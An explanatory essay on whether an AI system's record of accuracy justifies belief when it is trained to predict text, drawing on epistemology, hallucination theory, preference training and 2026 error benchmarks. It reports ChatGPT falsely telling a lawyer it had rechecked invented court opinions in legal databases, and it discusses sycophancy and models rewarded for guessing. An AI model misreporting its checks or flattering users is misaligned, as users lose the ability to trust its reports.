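# Can trust in an AI system rest on its track record when its mechanism is not designed to track truth?

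## What does it mean to trust an AI system on its record?

People who use an AI system for information mostly judge it by how often it turns out to be right. Developers publish test scores, hospitals and firms run trials, and users remember which answers helped them and which didn't. These results make up the system's track record, the observed history of its right and wrong outputs in tests or in use. Epistemologists, the philosophers who study knowledge and justified belief, have long asked when a good record justifies believing a source. AI makes the question harder because many systems are trained for a goal other than truth, such as predicting the next word of a text, yet their answers are mostly accurate. Philosophers disagree about whether a good record is enough to justify relying on such a system, or whether one also needs to know something about how it works.

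Two hypothetical medical question-answering systems each get 990 of the same 1,000 test questions right. The first, a lookup system, matches each question to an entry in a database that pharmacists and doctors maintain, and returns that entry. The second, a text predictor, is a language model, a program that has learned from a very large body of text which words tend to follow which. It produces whatever wording is most plausible as a reply. Do their equal scores justify relying on them equally?

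Both systems gave ten wrong answers on the test, but they behave differently when conditions change. Suppose a regulator halves the maximum dose of a drug. Once an editor corrects the entry, the lookup system returns the new dose. The text predictor will probably keep producing the old dose until somebody retrains it or supplies the new guidance, because most of its training text contains the old figure. Or suppose a nurse asks about a drug that does not exist. The lookup system finds no entry, while the text predictor may well produce a dose, worded just like its correct answers.

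Outputs track the truth when they depend on the facts, so that different facts would have produced different outputs. The lookup system tracks the truth only as long as its editors keep its database current. If the hospital stops paying them, the database will go out of date while the score of 990 stays on the brochure. The text predictor also has some connection to the facts, because people who were trying to get things right wrote much of the text it learned from. Many real products combine the two designs. Heersmink, de Rooij and colleagues observed in *A phenomenology and epistemology of large language models* that Google's chatbot Bard could already search the web in 2023, when the free version of ChatGPT could not.

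### Reliance and trust

Most philosophers who write about trust distinguish trusting a friend from relying on a bridge, though everyday English uses "trust" for both. In *Trust and Antitrust*, a 1986 article that shaped much of the later debate, Baier argues that trusting someone means depending on her good will toward you, while relying on her may only mean depending on her habits, her fears or her wish for profit. She remarks that after a poisoning scare, people who no longer trust the local shopkeeper may still have to buy from him, relying on his concern for his profits. Her best-known example is the philosopher Kant, whose neighbours used his regular habits as a clock. If he had slept in one day, they might have been disappointed, but he would not have let them down.

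Kant's neighbours could set their clocks by his daily routine because he had an excellent record of keeping to it, though he was not trying to tell them the time. Someone who uses a text predictor is in roughly the same position, because they rely on the record of a system that is not designed to track truth.

Katherine Hawley explained trust in terms of commitment, rather than good will as Baier had. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* retells her example of a colleague who always brings too much lunch and leaves some for you. You may come to rely on the leftovers, but if none appear one day you have no grounds for feeling betrayed, because your colleague never committed to feeding you. Nor do you have grounds for feeling betrayed by a shelf that gives way under a vase. But if you and your colleague had planned to eat together, they would owe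 you an apology.

Philosophers disagree about whether anyone can trust an AI system in this richer sense. Durán and Pozzi (2025), who survey the dispute in *Trust and Trustworthiness in AI*, describe trust in general as reliance plus an "extra factor", which different authors identify as good will, commitment or responsibility. Many of those authors think a machine cannot supply it. Simion and Kelp, whose view *Honesty and Its Limits* (2026) discusses, require less. They hold that an artefact's function brings norms with it, and that an artefact disposed to meet those norms can count as trustworthy. On a third, "rational choice" account, trusting someone is just estimating how likely they are to perform again from how regularly they have performed before. Its critics reply that this describes reliance rather than trust.

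The critics seem right about a system judged on its record, though it matters little whether we use the word "trust". A record can support a prediction, but good will and commitment offer something more. A doctor who cares whether a patient recovers will notice that a case is odd and check, so the patient has some reason to expect sound advice even in a situation the doctor has never met. A record alone offers no such reason, because it supports only expectations about cases that resemble the ones in it.

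Relying on an AI system can also be wrong for reasons unrelated to how well it predicts. Durán and Pozzi describe a neural network that sorted photographs of faces into "criminal" and "non-criminal" with a reported accuracy of about 95%. They would call the network reliable but still object to a judge sentencing anyone based on its output. Part of their objection concerns due process, and would apply even if the network were 100% accurate.

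### A person's word and an instrument's reading

A nurse can learn a patient's temperature by asking a colleague or by reading a thermometer. Taking the colleague's word is a case of testimony, which means acquiring beliefs from what others say or write. Magnus (2025), in *On trusting chatbots*, gives the example of a student who mentions being from Vermont. Magnus believes it, taking for granted that the student knows where home is and is being sincere. Sincerity is irrelevant when the nurse reads a thermometer. The nurse depends on the thermometer working properly, and usually somebody understands the mechanism well enough to vouch for it.

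Chatbots fit neither case well. Magnus finds their output closer to testimony than to perception, memory or any other traditional source of knowledge, but holds that chatbots have no beliefs in the usual sense and so can be neither sincere nor insincere. Heersmink and colleagues group beliefs from chatbots with beliefs from instruments, and warn that chatbot output only looks like testimony. They also argue that no expert could vouch for the models of 2023 by taking general responsibility for their answers, because nobody could explain why a particular prompt produced a particular answer.

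*Grounding Without Corrective Control* (2026) describes the chatbot as an heir. A language model inherits the texts that human testimony produced, but not the standing of someone who testifies, because it does not take responsibility for a claim as a speaker does. On this account, the inheritance supports belief only where the corrections people made to fit the facts survive data selection and training. *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI* (2026) takes a more practical approach. Because professionals may treat fluent output like testimony whether or not it is, the paper adopts two norms for human testifiers, competence and responsiveness to the people who depend on them, without attributing beliefs or intentions to the model.

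Classifying a source as an instrument or a colleague matters because people hold the two to different standards. A buyer might ask for an instrument's score, such as 990 out of 1,000, but hardly anyone asks a colleague for one.

### Judging a fluent chatbot

Most people have no test score to consult when they decide whether to believe a chatbot's answer. Magnus examines five methods that readers commonly use to judge unfamiliar sources and finds that each helps little with a chatbot.

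One way to decide whether to trust a text is to ask who wrote it. A chatbot's answer has no author who stands behind it, and Magnus argues that the chatbot cannot itself be an authority, because it models how people write but has no independent model of the world. In 2023 a judge fined two lawyers for citing court opinions that ChatGPT had made up. One of the lawyers had tried to verify the opinions by questioning ChatGPT itself, which answered that it had looked them up again in legal databases, though it had no access to any.

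Style is also a poor guide to whether an AI system knows its subject. A person who can write like a physicist has usually learned some physics, so fluency in human authors is weak evidence of knowledge. Training an AI system on text produces fluency directly, so that inference no longer holds.

A reader can reject an answer when its content is implausible, but plausible content is a much weaker reason to accept one, because a chatbot may word a guess exactly as it words a well-supported claim. Magnus asked ChatGPT about the James–Rudner–Douglas thesis, a label from the philosophy of science that only a handful of papers use. ChatGPT named its originators as William James, Karl Popper and C. I. Lewis. A reader can reject this answer because the name of the thesis is enough to show that it is wrong.

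A more careful reader might test the source on matters she already knows and, if it does well, believe it on the rest. Magnus calls this calibration and points out that it is an inference from a track record. It works with an ordinary source because it would be a strange coincidence if the source's knowledge ran out exactly where the reader's does. It failed with ChatGPT, which could be pretty good on the much-discussed argument from inductive risk, which concerns the consequences of scientific error, and flatly wrong about a closely related thesis a moment later. Asking several chatbots, or one chatbot several times, adds little independent support. A reader who checks the answers against traditional sources could have consulted those sources in the first place.

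Magnus's examples come from ChatGPT 3.5, and some of the argument is now out of date. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (Marchal, Chan and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Google, describes research agents that compare findings across several sources and backtrack when they conflict. A reader can now often follow a citation to a real author. Magnus's doubt about well-phrased replies has held up better, and it now extends to well-argued ones. Marchal and colleagues note that the reasoning a model writes out may be a plausible story about an answer that was already fixed.

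The trouble with calibration applies to the two medical systems, because a benchmark is calibration on a large scale. A thousand questions are a far better test than the handful one reader might try. Magnus also objects that no single accuracy figure fits a chatbot, since accuracy varies with the version, the topic and the wording of the prompt. Testing one fixed version on one subject partly answers this objection, as long as users keep to that version and subject and ask the kind of question the testers asked.

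### Two kinds of evidence

The score of 990 is behaviour-based evidence, which comes only from what a system outputs, such as test results and records of use. Mechanism-based evidence concerns how the outputs come about, and includes the training objective, the internal computation and the checks people have built around the system. The fact that the lookup system reads from a maintained database is mechanism-based evidence. Someone who knew only the two scores could not tell the systems apart.

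Durán and Pozzi organise the debate about reliable AI along similar lines. Supporters of transparency want to open the black box to see why it produced a given output. Supporters of "computational reliabilism" accept that the system will stay opaque and look for signs of reliability elsewhere. These signs include sound design and validation, and scrutiny by other scientists, so their position is not based purely on the system's behaviour. When a machine-learning system from the company BenevolentAI pointed to the drug baricitinib as a treatment for COVID-19, other researchers warned that it might raise the risk of herpes infections in some patients, and the team advised caution for that group. Confidence in the refined recommendation rested partly on that exchange, which an accuracy score would not reflect.

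A system's track record and an explanation of how it reached its answer both have limits as evidence. Marchal and colleagues expect that where AI systems come to know more than the people grading them, evaluators will have to judge qualities of the process instead of the accuracy of answers, such as whether the reasoning is consistent and testable. Durán and Pozzi point out that knowing exactly why a program classed a mole as melanoma, for example because it was over 6 mm wide and asymmetrical, does not tell us whether the classification is correct.

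A system's reliability is also distinct from anyone's evidence of it. A thermometer that nobody has tested may be perfectly accurate. People can also have what looks like good evidence for trusting someone unreliable. Zholia Alemi practised as a psychiatrist for more than twenty years without any medical qualification, and her patients presumably thought they had good grounds for confidence in her. The text predictor might have scored 990 because the test questions and their answers were in its training text. In that case the score would be poor evidence about question 1,001, however good the system was.

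### Defeaters

News of such a leak would be what philosophers call a defeater, information that takes away the justification for a belief. Pollock's *Defeasible Reasoning* distinguishes two kinds. A rebutting defeater is a reason to think the conclusion false. If someone who has seen only white swans concludes that all swans are white, seeing a black one in Australia rebuts that conclusion. An undercutting defeater removes the support for a conclusion without showing it to be false. Suppose Herbert, an ornithologist, says that not all swans are white, and then Simon, who is very reliable, says that Herbert is incompetent. Herbert may still be right by accident, but his statement is no longer much of a reason to believe the claim.

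A user who learns that developers trained the text predictor to produce plausible text learns nothing about the right dose of any drug, so this news, if it is a defeater at all, is an undercutting one. Heersmink and colleagues suggest that experienced users may already have such a defeater, because they know that ChatGPT is prone to "hallucinate", or produce fluent falsehoods. But in Pollock's scheme a defeater can itself be defeated. If Simon, who called Herbert unreliable, turned out to be a liar, Herbert's word would count again. So it remains open whether a long and good record could restore the confidence that users lost on learning about the mechanism.

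### Warrant with and without reasons

Warrant is whatever gives a person the epistemic right to hold a belief. Sometimes it consists of reasons the person has. A hospital pharmacist who has read the test report, for example, can point to the 990 correct answers. But a four-year-old who sees a dog in the garden surely has a right to believe it is there, even though she could say nothing about the reliability of eyesight. A patient who types a question into the lookup system without knowing about the score or the database seems more like the child than the pharmacist. Whether the patient has any warrant for believing the answer depends on what warrant requires, and three philosophers give different accounts of that.

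Alvin Goldman requires a belief to come from a process that tends to produce true beliefs, but the believer need not know that the process tends to do so.

Tyler Burge argues that a hearer may accept an intelligible message that presents something as true, even without reasons to think the speaker is reliable, unless there are grounds for doubt. His reason is that intelligibility is a sign of a rational source, and rational sources are, other things being equal, sources of truth.

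Jennifer Lackey requires that the speaker's statement be reliable and that the hearer have positive reasons for accepting it. Those reasons need not fully justify the belief on their own, but they cannot themselves be based on testimony.

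## Are language models designed to produce truths?

Goldman, Burge and Lackey would all want to know where a chatbot's answer comes from. A common reply is that language models are not designed to produce truths. This can mean that developers trained the model towards some goal other than truth. It can also mean that the model's outputs do not depend on the facts, or that the system cannot detect and correct a new error, such as giving a drug dose that changed last week.

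Training a language model to predict text does not imply that its outputs are independent of the facts or that it cannot correct new errors. Routledge (2025), in *ChatGPT is not bullshit*, points out that a compass responds only to the Earth's magnetic field and still helps a walker find geographic north. Text can link a model to the facts in a similar way. If France had a different capital, people would have written different books, and a model trained on those books would give a different answer. Its outputs can therefore depend on the facts even though it was trained to predict text. A programmer can also connect the model to software that runs the code it writes and returns any error messages. The combined system can then correct a mistake it has just made, without any change to the training target.

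Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025), in *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, come close to making all three claims. They describe text generation as a random walk through a graph of words, in which true and false continuations are drawn from the same distribution. They argue that, without outside help, an output is grounded only when the pattern of probabilities "happens to coincide" with the facts. But the match is hardly a coincidence when people who had checked the facts wrote the training text. The match is closer in some subjects than in others, partly because of the details of training.

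### Predicting the next word

Training starts with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict a very large collection of text. At each point in a passage it assigns a probability to every possible next word (strictly, to every token, which may be only part of a word). The training program compares these probabilities with the word that actually comes next and computes a loss, a number that measures how badly the model predicted the passage:

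$$L = -\sum_{t} \log p(w_t \mid w_1, \dots, w_{t-1})$$

Here *w_t* is the word at position *t*, and *p* is the probability the model gave it based on the words before it. With natural logarithms, a word with a probability of 0.5 adds 0.69 to the loss, and a word with a probability of 0.01 adds 4.6. The program then changes the model's internal numbers slightly to lower the loss, and repeats this over the whole collection.

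Nothing in the formula refers to the world. Suppose the collection contains ten sentences about the maximum dose of a drug, identical except that nine give the old figure and one gives the new, correct figure. A model that gives the old figure a probability of 0.9 and the new one 0.1 has an average loss of about 0.33 on that word. A model that reverses these probabilities has an average loss of about 2.08. Because training reduces the loss, it pushes the model towards the outdated figure.

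The model is not trained to produce truths at this stage, but it learns many anyway. When most writers agree and are right, the most likely continuation is also true. Routledge's example is "Shakespeare wrote Romeo and", which most likely continues with "Juliet".

Some of the mathematical theory of hallucination also leaves out truth. *Innovation* (2026) describes an earlier framework by Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala, in which a fact is any statement that the source of the training documents can produce. If a model learned from Wikipedia, a statement that Wikipedia doesn't contain would be a hallucination even if it were true, while a mistake copied from Wikipedia would not be.

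### Errors from error-free text

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) prove in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that a model that has learned to predict text well will make mistakes even if its training text contained none. In one example of such mistakes, they asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew, and in three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong.

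Their proof links writing true statements to the task of telling true statements from false ones. Take a mixture that is half true statements from the training text and half random plausible errors. Use the language model to sort them, by accepting a statement if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. Then

$$\text{err} \;\geq\; 2 \cdot \text{err}_{\text{iiv}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

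Here, err is the probability that the model generates an error, err_iiv ("is it valid?") is the share of the mixture that the model sorts wrongly, and |V| is the number of valid statements. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration, which is the gap between the total probability the model gives to the statements it accepts and how often those statements occur in the source of the training text.

If the model accepts a false statement, it has given that statement a fairly high probability and will sometimes generate it. If it rejects a true one, it has given too little probability to a statement in the training text. A calibrated model must spread the missing probability over statements it rates as unlikely, and when far more of those are false than true, nearly all of that probability goes to false ones. The factor of two appears because true and false statements each make up half of the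 mixture. So if the model sorts 10% of the mixture wrongly and the other terms are tiny, at least about 20% of what it generates will be wrong.

The other terms are often tiny. A birthday has one right date and 364 wrong ones, so |V|/|E| is small. Pretraining keeps δ small, because a model with a large δ could lower its loss just by rescaling its probabilities. The errors therefore result from doing the training task well.

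Birthdays are especially hard for language models because no pattern connects a name with a date. Kalai and colleagues show that if 20% of the birthday facts in the training text appear exactly once, a base model (one that has only been through pretraining) should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Models seldom get Einstein's birthday wrong, because many texts repeat it, and those texts give that date because he was born on it. If the training text never mentions a person, the model's answer depends only on what dates usually look like. Whether outputs depend on the facts is therefore a matter of degree, even within one model and one kind of question.

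The proof does not show that every system must hallucinate. A program that answers only from a database and a calculator, and otherwise replies "I don't know", never hallucinates. The lookup system in the medical example is close to this design.

### Learning what people prefer

A base model continues text, which is not the same as answering questions helpfully. To turn it into a chatbot, developers commonly use reinforcement learning from human feedback. Raters see two answers to the same question and choose the one they prefer. The developers then train a second program, the reward model, to predict these choices. In the usual version it gives each answer a score *r*, and the predicted probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is

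$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A) - r(B))}}$$

Finally, the developers adjust the language model to produce answers with high scores.

Training on human ratings targets approval. If raters like people to agree with them, an answer that endorses a user's mistake can score higher than one that corrects it. Researchers call this tendency sycophancy. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) proposes an index of indifference to truth and counts sycophancy as one form of that indifference. *The Polite Liar* (2025) makes the stronger claim that training does not push the model towards truth at all, because raters reward fluency, helpfulness and tone, none of which encodes truth.

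When a language model is trained on raters' preferences, truth seems to be part of the target only where the raters know or check the facts. A rater who looks up a drug's dose will mark down an answer that gets it wrong, and Kalai and colleagues cite several studies in which training on preferences reduced hallucinations, including common misconceptions. Brett Reynolds's *Grounding Without Corrective Control* points out that what raters approve of is itself a fact, and that a sycophantic model tracks it accurately. Such a model's answers about medicine become more accurate only if the raters' judgments draw on medical evidence.

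Reinforcement learning can also make a model's probabilities less informative. A forecaster is well calibrated if, for example, it rains on about 70% of the days they give a 70% chance of rain. OpenAI's charts for GPT-4, which Kalai and colleagues reprint, show that the model was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and less well calibrated after it.

### Answers that a program can check

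For some tasks, developers do not need a rater's opinion. A program can run the model's code against tests, compare its final number with a known answer or check a formal proof, and the model earns a reward only if its answer passes. For these tasks, developers now train language models to be correct, at least as far as the check captures correctness, and not only to sound plausible. Incomplete tests may still reward code that contains a bug.

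The reward applies only to what the checker tests, and only during training. Reynolds points out that a model that has learned arithmetic with a checker still can't confirm whether today's figure is right. So having truth as a training target is neither necessary nor sufficient for a system to be able to correct a new error.

Rewarding correct answers also encourages models to guess, which Kalai and colleagues compare to students guessing in an exam. Most tests of language models give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a 30% chance of being right would score 0.3 points on average by guessing and none by answering "I don't know". Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for expressing uncertainty, and the tenth gave partial credit. Developers who want to rank high on leaderboards therefore have a reason to build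 models that guess.

They propose stating a confidence threshold *t* in the instructions and deducting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for each wrong answer. With a threshold of 90%, the penalty is 0.9/0.1, or 9 points. If a model has a probability *p* of being right, its expected score from answering is *p* − 9(1 − *p*), which is positive only if *p* is above 0.9.

| Chance of being right | Expected points from answering, no penalty | Expected points from answering, 9-point penalty | Points for "I don't know" |
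|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.30 | −6.0 | 0 |
| 80% | 0.80 | −1.0 | 0 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.5 | 0 |

The grading method would matter to a hospital comparing medical systems. Suppose another system answers 990 of the 1,000 questions correctly and says "I don't know" to the other ten. Ordinary grading gives it 990 points, the same as the text predictor, which got its ten wrong. With the 9-point penalty, the cautious system still scores 990, but the text predictor drops to 900.

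### Retrieval and tools

Many chatbots now search for documents before they answer (called retrieval) or use tools such as calculators and databases. Adding a search engine doesn't change the model's original training target, but it lets the answer include current facts. If the search finds a regulator's notice about a new drug dose, the answer can change the same day.

A retrieval system may not find the right text. Reynolds describes an out-of-date index that returns an old record, software that splits a document in the wrong place and supplies only half a record, and a search that returns a passage with similar wording but the wrong content.

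Quattrociocchi and colleagues think these additions make a system more convincing rather than more knowledgeable. They may be right about what the model understands. But a nurse who needs the current dose has more reason to care whether the answer can change when the dose changes, and a working search makes that possible.

### The "bullshit" argument

In 2024 the philosophers Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater argued that ChatGPT's output is bullshit in Harry Frankfurt's sense. Frankfurt's bullshitter is indifferent to the truth, unlike a liar, who pays attention to it in order to hide it. Wyatt's *Output first* sets out their position and the dispute that followed. Hicks, Humphries and Slater object to calling a chatbot's errors "hallucinations" because the word suggests a failed attempt to perceive the world. They distinguish hard bullshit, which is intended to mislead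 the audience about the speaker's agenda, from soft bullshit, which involves indifference to truth without that intention.

"ChatGPT is bullshit" argues that ChatGPT produces at least soft bullshit, which is text made with indifference to its truth. If ChatGPT has no intentions, it does not intend to convey truths. If it does have intentions, they come from its design, which aims at convincing, human-like text. The paper leaves open whether ChatGPT also produces hard bullshit, since that depends on whether it has intentions at all. It also accepts that a chatbot can be right more often than chance, because true sentences are often likely ones.

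According to Wyatt, David Gunkel and Simon Coghlan reply that models which developers have tuned for correctness appear to track the truth, so it is misleading to call them wholly indifferent to it. They add that the comparison with a human bullshitter is strained, because a human could have cared about the truth and it is doubtful that a chatbot could. They also object that the argument would make every output bullshit. Wyatt contrasts a list of five articles that don't exist with a chatbot's referee report that finds real flaws in a draft, and only the list seems to be bullshit. Wyatt therefore proposes to judge the output instead of the process, and to call an assertion bullshit if it is offered as a contribution to an inquiry but furthers none of the inquiry's aims.

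Routledge objects that Frankfurt's bullshitter has an ulterior motive and a chatbot has none. An actor rehearsing lines is also indifferent to their truth, but isn't bullshitting. In a longer journal article, *Has the world gone botshit crazy?* (2025), Routledge argues that earlier replies, including Gunkel and Coghlan's, did not fully answer the argument on its own terms. Hicks, Humphries and Slater could reply that soft bullshit, as they define it, requires no motive.

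Whether chatbot output counts as "bullshit" settles little about whether people can rely on it. Wyatt borrows an example from Florian Cova in which a waiter describes sardines in oil as "the Prince of the Seas in his Sauce of the Fruits of Provence". The description is bullshit, yet it tracks the truth, since an experienced diner could work out roughly what the dish was. The 2024 argument supports a claim about what chatbots are designed for. It doesn't show that their outputs are independent of the facts, and it doesn't help a user judge whether a chatbot is more reliable about Einstein's birthday than about a stranger's.

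### Inherited and live correction

Reynolds thinks what is missing is a route by which the facts can reach the answer, rather than the better attitude that the Frankfurt diagnosis calls for. Such a route can be inherited or live. A model can inherit correction from the people who checked and revised its training texts, but it can equally inherit the results of other pressures. For example, a model trained on a large body of propaganda would reflect corrections that writers made to please an audience or a party. Inheritance stops when training stops, so a later change in the facts cannot reach the model this way.

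Live correction requires a working path from a new fact to a changed output. The new information has to reach the system, which must then detect that its output no longer fits. The check must not repeat the mistake it is meant to catch. The mismatch must also be specific enough to show what needs fixing, and the system has to make the correction in time. Reynolds imagines a thermometer with a separate monitor that correctly reports when the readings drift. Every step but the last works, and the readings are never corrected because the staff ignore every alert.

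Reynolds assesses the whole arrangement of model, tools, records and reviewers, so the staff count as part of the system here. The arrangement's corrections may also be temporary. If a user corrects a chatbot, it may get the answer right for the rest of the conversation, but the next user will get the same mistake unless something stores the correction.

On this account, the text predictor in the medical example has only the inherited kind of correction, while the lookup system has live correction. A test on a single day could easily miss the difference.

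Reynolds also predicts that systems that rely on text alone will do well on subjects that many stable texts cover, and badly on recent events, obscure sources and new measurements. They should reproduce general patterns better than exact details such as quotations, identifiers and lists of authors. Reynolds suggests testing the theory by giving a clinical system a search tool and a measuring tool. Search should mainly help with questions that published guidelines answer, and measurement with questions about a particular patient's current state. So far Reynolds has tried out the paper's method of analysis only on simulated data, which cannot confirm predictions about real systems.

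### Error rates in 2026

Recent error rates fit these predictions fairly well, though nobody collected them to test the predictions. They also vary widely with the kind of question.

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, updated in October 2026, tests models on factual questions from fields such as law, health and engineering. The net score subtracts wrong answers from right ones and does not penalise refusals to answer. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, at 68%, and a net score of 46, so about 22% of its answers were wrong. Gemini 4 Carbon had a higher net score of 54. It gave wrong answers to only 11% of the questions it failed to get right, so overall it got roughly 59% right and 5% wrong. A ranking by accuracy alone would favour the model that made over four times as many errors. When Artificial Analysis (2025) launched the benchmark, the best models scored only slightly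 above zero. The new version leaves out questions that had become too easy, so the real improvement is probably larger than the rise in scores.

Models have improved less at avoiding invented names in computer code. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) tested five models on programming requests, with almost 40,000 responses from each, and counted references to software packages that do not exist. These made up between 3.63% of all package mentions (Claude Haiku 4.5) and 5.02% (GPT-5.4-mini). The best model in an earlier study, GPT-4 Turbo, had a rate of 3.59%. Package names are the sort of exact detail that Reynolds expects models to get wrong. A tool that looked up each name in a package registry would catch most of these errors. The five models are weaker than the best ones of late 2026, whose rates may be lower.

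*PhantomBench* (2026) is relevant to the nurse's question about a drug that does not exist. It tested older, openly available models on made-up concepts. When asked what such a concept meant, the models treated it as real in 33.4% of cases, but when asked whether it existed, they were wrong in only 16.2%. Overall error rates for individual models ranged from 7.3% for Llama 3.1 8B to 73.3% for Gemma 3. Models that declined more often to describe made-up concepts also tended to decline more often when the concept was real, which lost them some correct answers.

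For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, fact-checkers at the British charity Full Fact asked leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks and marked the answers to 22 of the questions by hand. Many answers were accurate, and no chatbot repeated the main piece of misinformation behind the more sensitive questions. But some chatbots presented outdated information as current or missed a change in a policy or a figure, and several gave rules from one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied everywhere.

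## Is a reliable process enough to justify belief?

If a chatbot is mostly right about some subject, the beliefs people form by trusting its answers on that subject will mostly be true, whatever its developers trained it to do. Reliabilists hold that this kind of reliability makes beliefs justified. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* describes an early version by David Armstrong, who in 1973 compared a belief that reliably indicates the truth to a thermometer that reliably indicates the temperature.

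In *What Is Justified Belief?*, Goldman (1979) proposed that a belief's justification depends on the reliability of the process that produced it. He argued for this by comparing ways of forming beliefs that people regard as faulty, such as wishful thinking and guesswork, with ones they respect, such as eyesight and careful reasoning. The faulty ones often lead to error, while the respected ones mostly lead to truth.

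### Goldman's three conditions

Under Goldman's simplest condition, a belief that does not rest on other beliefs is justified if it comes from a reliable process, meaning one that tends to produce true beliefs. A nurse who looks at a screen and believes that it displays the words "two tablets" meets this condition, because eyesight at that distance is seldom wrong. Goldman sets no minimum rate of true beliefs, allows for occasional errors and treats justification as a matter of degree. Someone who saw a mountain goat from 30 yards away has a better-justified belief that it was a goat than someone who glimpsed it far off.

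He also leaves open whether a "tendency" is the actual long-run share of beliefs that are true or the share that would be true across realistic situations. The two may differ for the text predictor in the medical example, though people usually assume they agree. If regulators happen not to revise doses, its answers could stay 99% accurate for years, even though an ordinary round of revisions would make many of them wrong.

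The nurse's next step, from "the screen shows two tablets" to "the right dose is two tablets", starts from another belief, so a different condition applies. Because nobody can expect reasoning to turn false premises into true conclusions, Goldman calls a process conditionally reliable if enough of its conclusions are true when its inputs are true. A belief from such a process is justified if the input beliefs are justified too. The nurse's belief about what the screen shows is justified, and her inference from it to the dose is conditionally reliable if the doses the system displays are mostly right. Her belief about the dose can then be justified even if she knows nothing about the system's score.

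Goldman intends this result. He holds that someone who learned a fact from excellent evidence years ago and has since forgotten the evidence is still justified in believing it.

A pharmacist who has read the test report also relies on the belief that the system is usually right, and that belief must be justified too. Goldman regards conclusions from random or varied samples as better justified than conclusions from a narrow one, so a thousand test questions about common painkillers would give little support to beliefs about cancer drugs. The earlier history of a belief also matters. Suppose a hospital manager believes a chatbot is accurate only because he has paid for it, and then reasons flawlessly from that belief. Goldman grants that the manager has done well considering where he started, but this is not the kind of justification that goes with knowledge.

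The remaining condition deals with defeaters. *Process Reliabilism's Troubles with Defeat* (Beddor, 2015) illustrates the need for it with Consuela, who sees a red vase in good light. A usually reliable informant then tells her that it is a white vase under a red lamp, and she ignores him. Her eyesight is as reliable as ever, yet most people judge that her belief is no longer justified. To handle such cases, Goldman requires that the person have no other reliable process available that would have led her not to believe if she had used it as well. Consuela fails this condition because she could have taken the informant's word into account, and she would then have given up her belief.

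### What users already know about the mechanism

Goldman uses "available" for processes such as recalling evidence one already has and working out its implications. He excludes gathering new evidence, since a belief can be justified even if further research would have changed the person's mind. A user who has never heard how language models work therefore has no defeater under this condition, even if five minutes of reading would have made them doubt the answer. Someone who has read about next-word prediction may have one, because they could recall what they read while looking at the answer.

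Whether thinking about a chatbot's training would lead a well-informed user to stop believing its answer depends on the question. The user will still believe the chatbot about Einstein's birthday, because so many texts repeat the date, but would probably suspend judgment about a stranger's birthday or a dose that may have changed last month. So evidence about the mechanism can trigger Goldman's last condition for some of a model's answers and not for others.

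A user who never reads the warning printed under each answer is a harder case. Beddor discusses a similar case from Hilary Kornblith, in which a physicist never listens to criticism and so doesn't hear a colleague's devastating objection. Goldman later seemed to agree that the physicist's belief is defeated. Beddor doubts that Goldman's 1979 condition gives this result, because listening to a colleague looks like gathering new evidence.

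Beddor mainly objects that Goldman's condition depends on what a person would do after reflecting, when it should depend on what they have reason to do. Harry sees a tree, and he is also very good at predicting what advice a famous sceptic would give. If he thought about that advice, he would stop believing in the tree. He isn't thinking about it and has no good reason to doubt his eyes, but the condition counts his belief as defeated. Clarence believes that a friend's department will advertise a job. The head of the department tells him that it has cancelled the search, but Clarence hates the man so deeply that no amount of reflection would make him accept it. The condition therefore doesn't count Clarence's belief as defeated, even though he has good reason to give it up.

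Chatbot users can resemble either of them. A user who panics at any thought of hallucination would lose justification for every answer, including well-supported ones, while a devotee whom no evidence could move would keep it for all of them. Beddor suggests that a belief is instead defeated when the person has good enough reason to abandon it. This gives more sensible verdicts, but Goldman wanted to explain justification without notions like "good reason", and Beddor thinks it will be hard to define that notion in reliabilist terms. Users would also still have to decide whether next-word training is a good reason to doubt an answer, and they can't decide that from the number of true and false answers alone.

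### Reliability without a design for truth

None of the three conditions involves a process's purpose. For Goldman, a process is an operation that turns inputs into beliefs, and its reliability depends only on how often those beliefs are true. A system's training target therefore does not directly affect whether its users' beliefs are justified, but it is evidence of how reliable the system is and how long it will remain reliable.

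Goldman worried about a case in which a benevolent demon arranges the world so that people's wishes usually come true. Wishful thinking would then be reliable, but it seems odd to call the beliefs it produces justified. Goldman was unsure how to respond. One could accept that the beliefs are justified, or count only a process's success in surroundings that nobody has arranged to fit people's beliefs. One could also ask whether the process is reliable in the actual world rather than the imagined one.

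None of these answers counts against the text predictor merely because it was trained to produce plausible text. Its accuracy comes largely from writers who fitted their words to the facts, whereas the demon changes the facts to match the wishes. A developer who trains a model on questions from an upcoming test is closer to the demon, since the model may succeed only where somebody has arranged for it to.

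### Norman and Truetemp

Two thought experiments suggest that reliability is not enough to justify belief. Laurence BonJour imagined Norman, who has a completely reliable power of clairvoyance but no evidence for or against having it. This power leads him to believe, correctly, that the President is in New York. In Keith Lehrer's example, a surgeon secretly implants a device in Mr Truetemp's head that measures the temperature and gives him accurate beliefs about it. He accepts these beliefs without wondering where they come from. Many philosophers judge that neither man's belief is justified, because from his own point of view he has no more reason to trust it than to trust a hunch.

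According to Beddor, Goldman suggested in 1986 that both beliefs have some initial justification but are defeated. Norman, for example, could reflect that he has no evidence that he or anyone else has such a power. Jack Lyons instead revised the theory so that these beliefs lack even initial justification. A reliabilist could also accept that the beliefs are justified and say they seem unjustified because the stories are so strange.

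A patient who reads an accurate dose on a screen and knows nothing of the system's record is in some ways like Norman. But the patient knows that the answer came from a product, and can look for reviews of it or complain to the company that sells it. Truetemp is more like a nurse whose software inserts correct doses into her notes without her knowledge, so that she thinks she wrote them herself. She would be right nearly every time, but if she learned what had happened, she would want to know more about the software before giving another injection.

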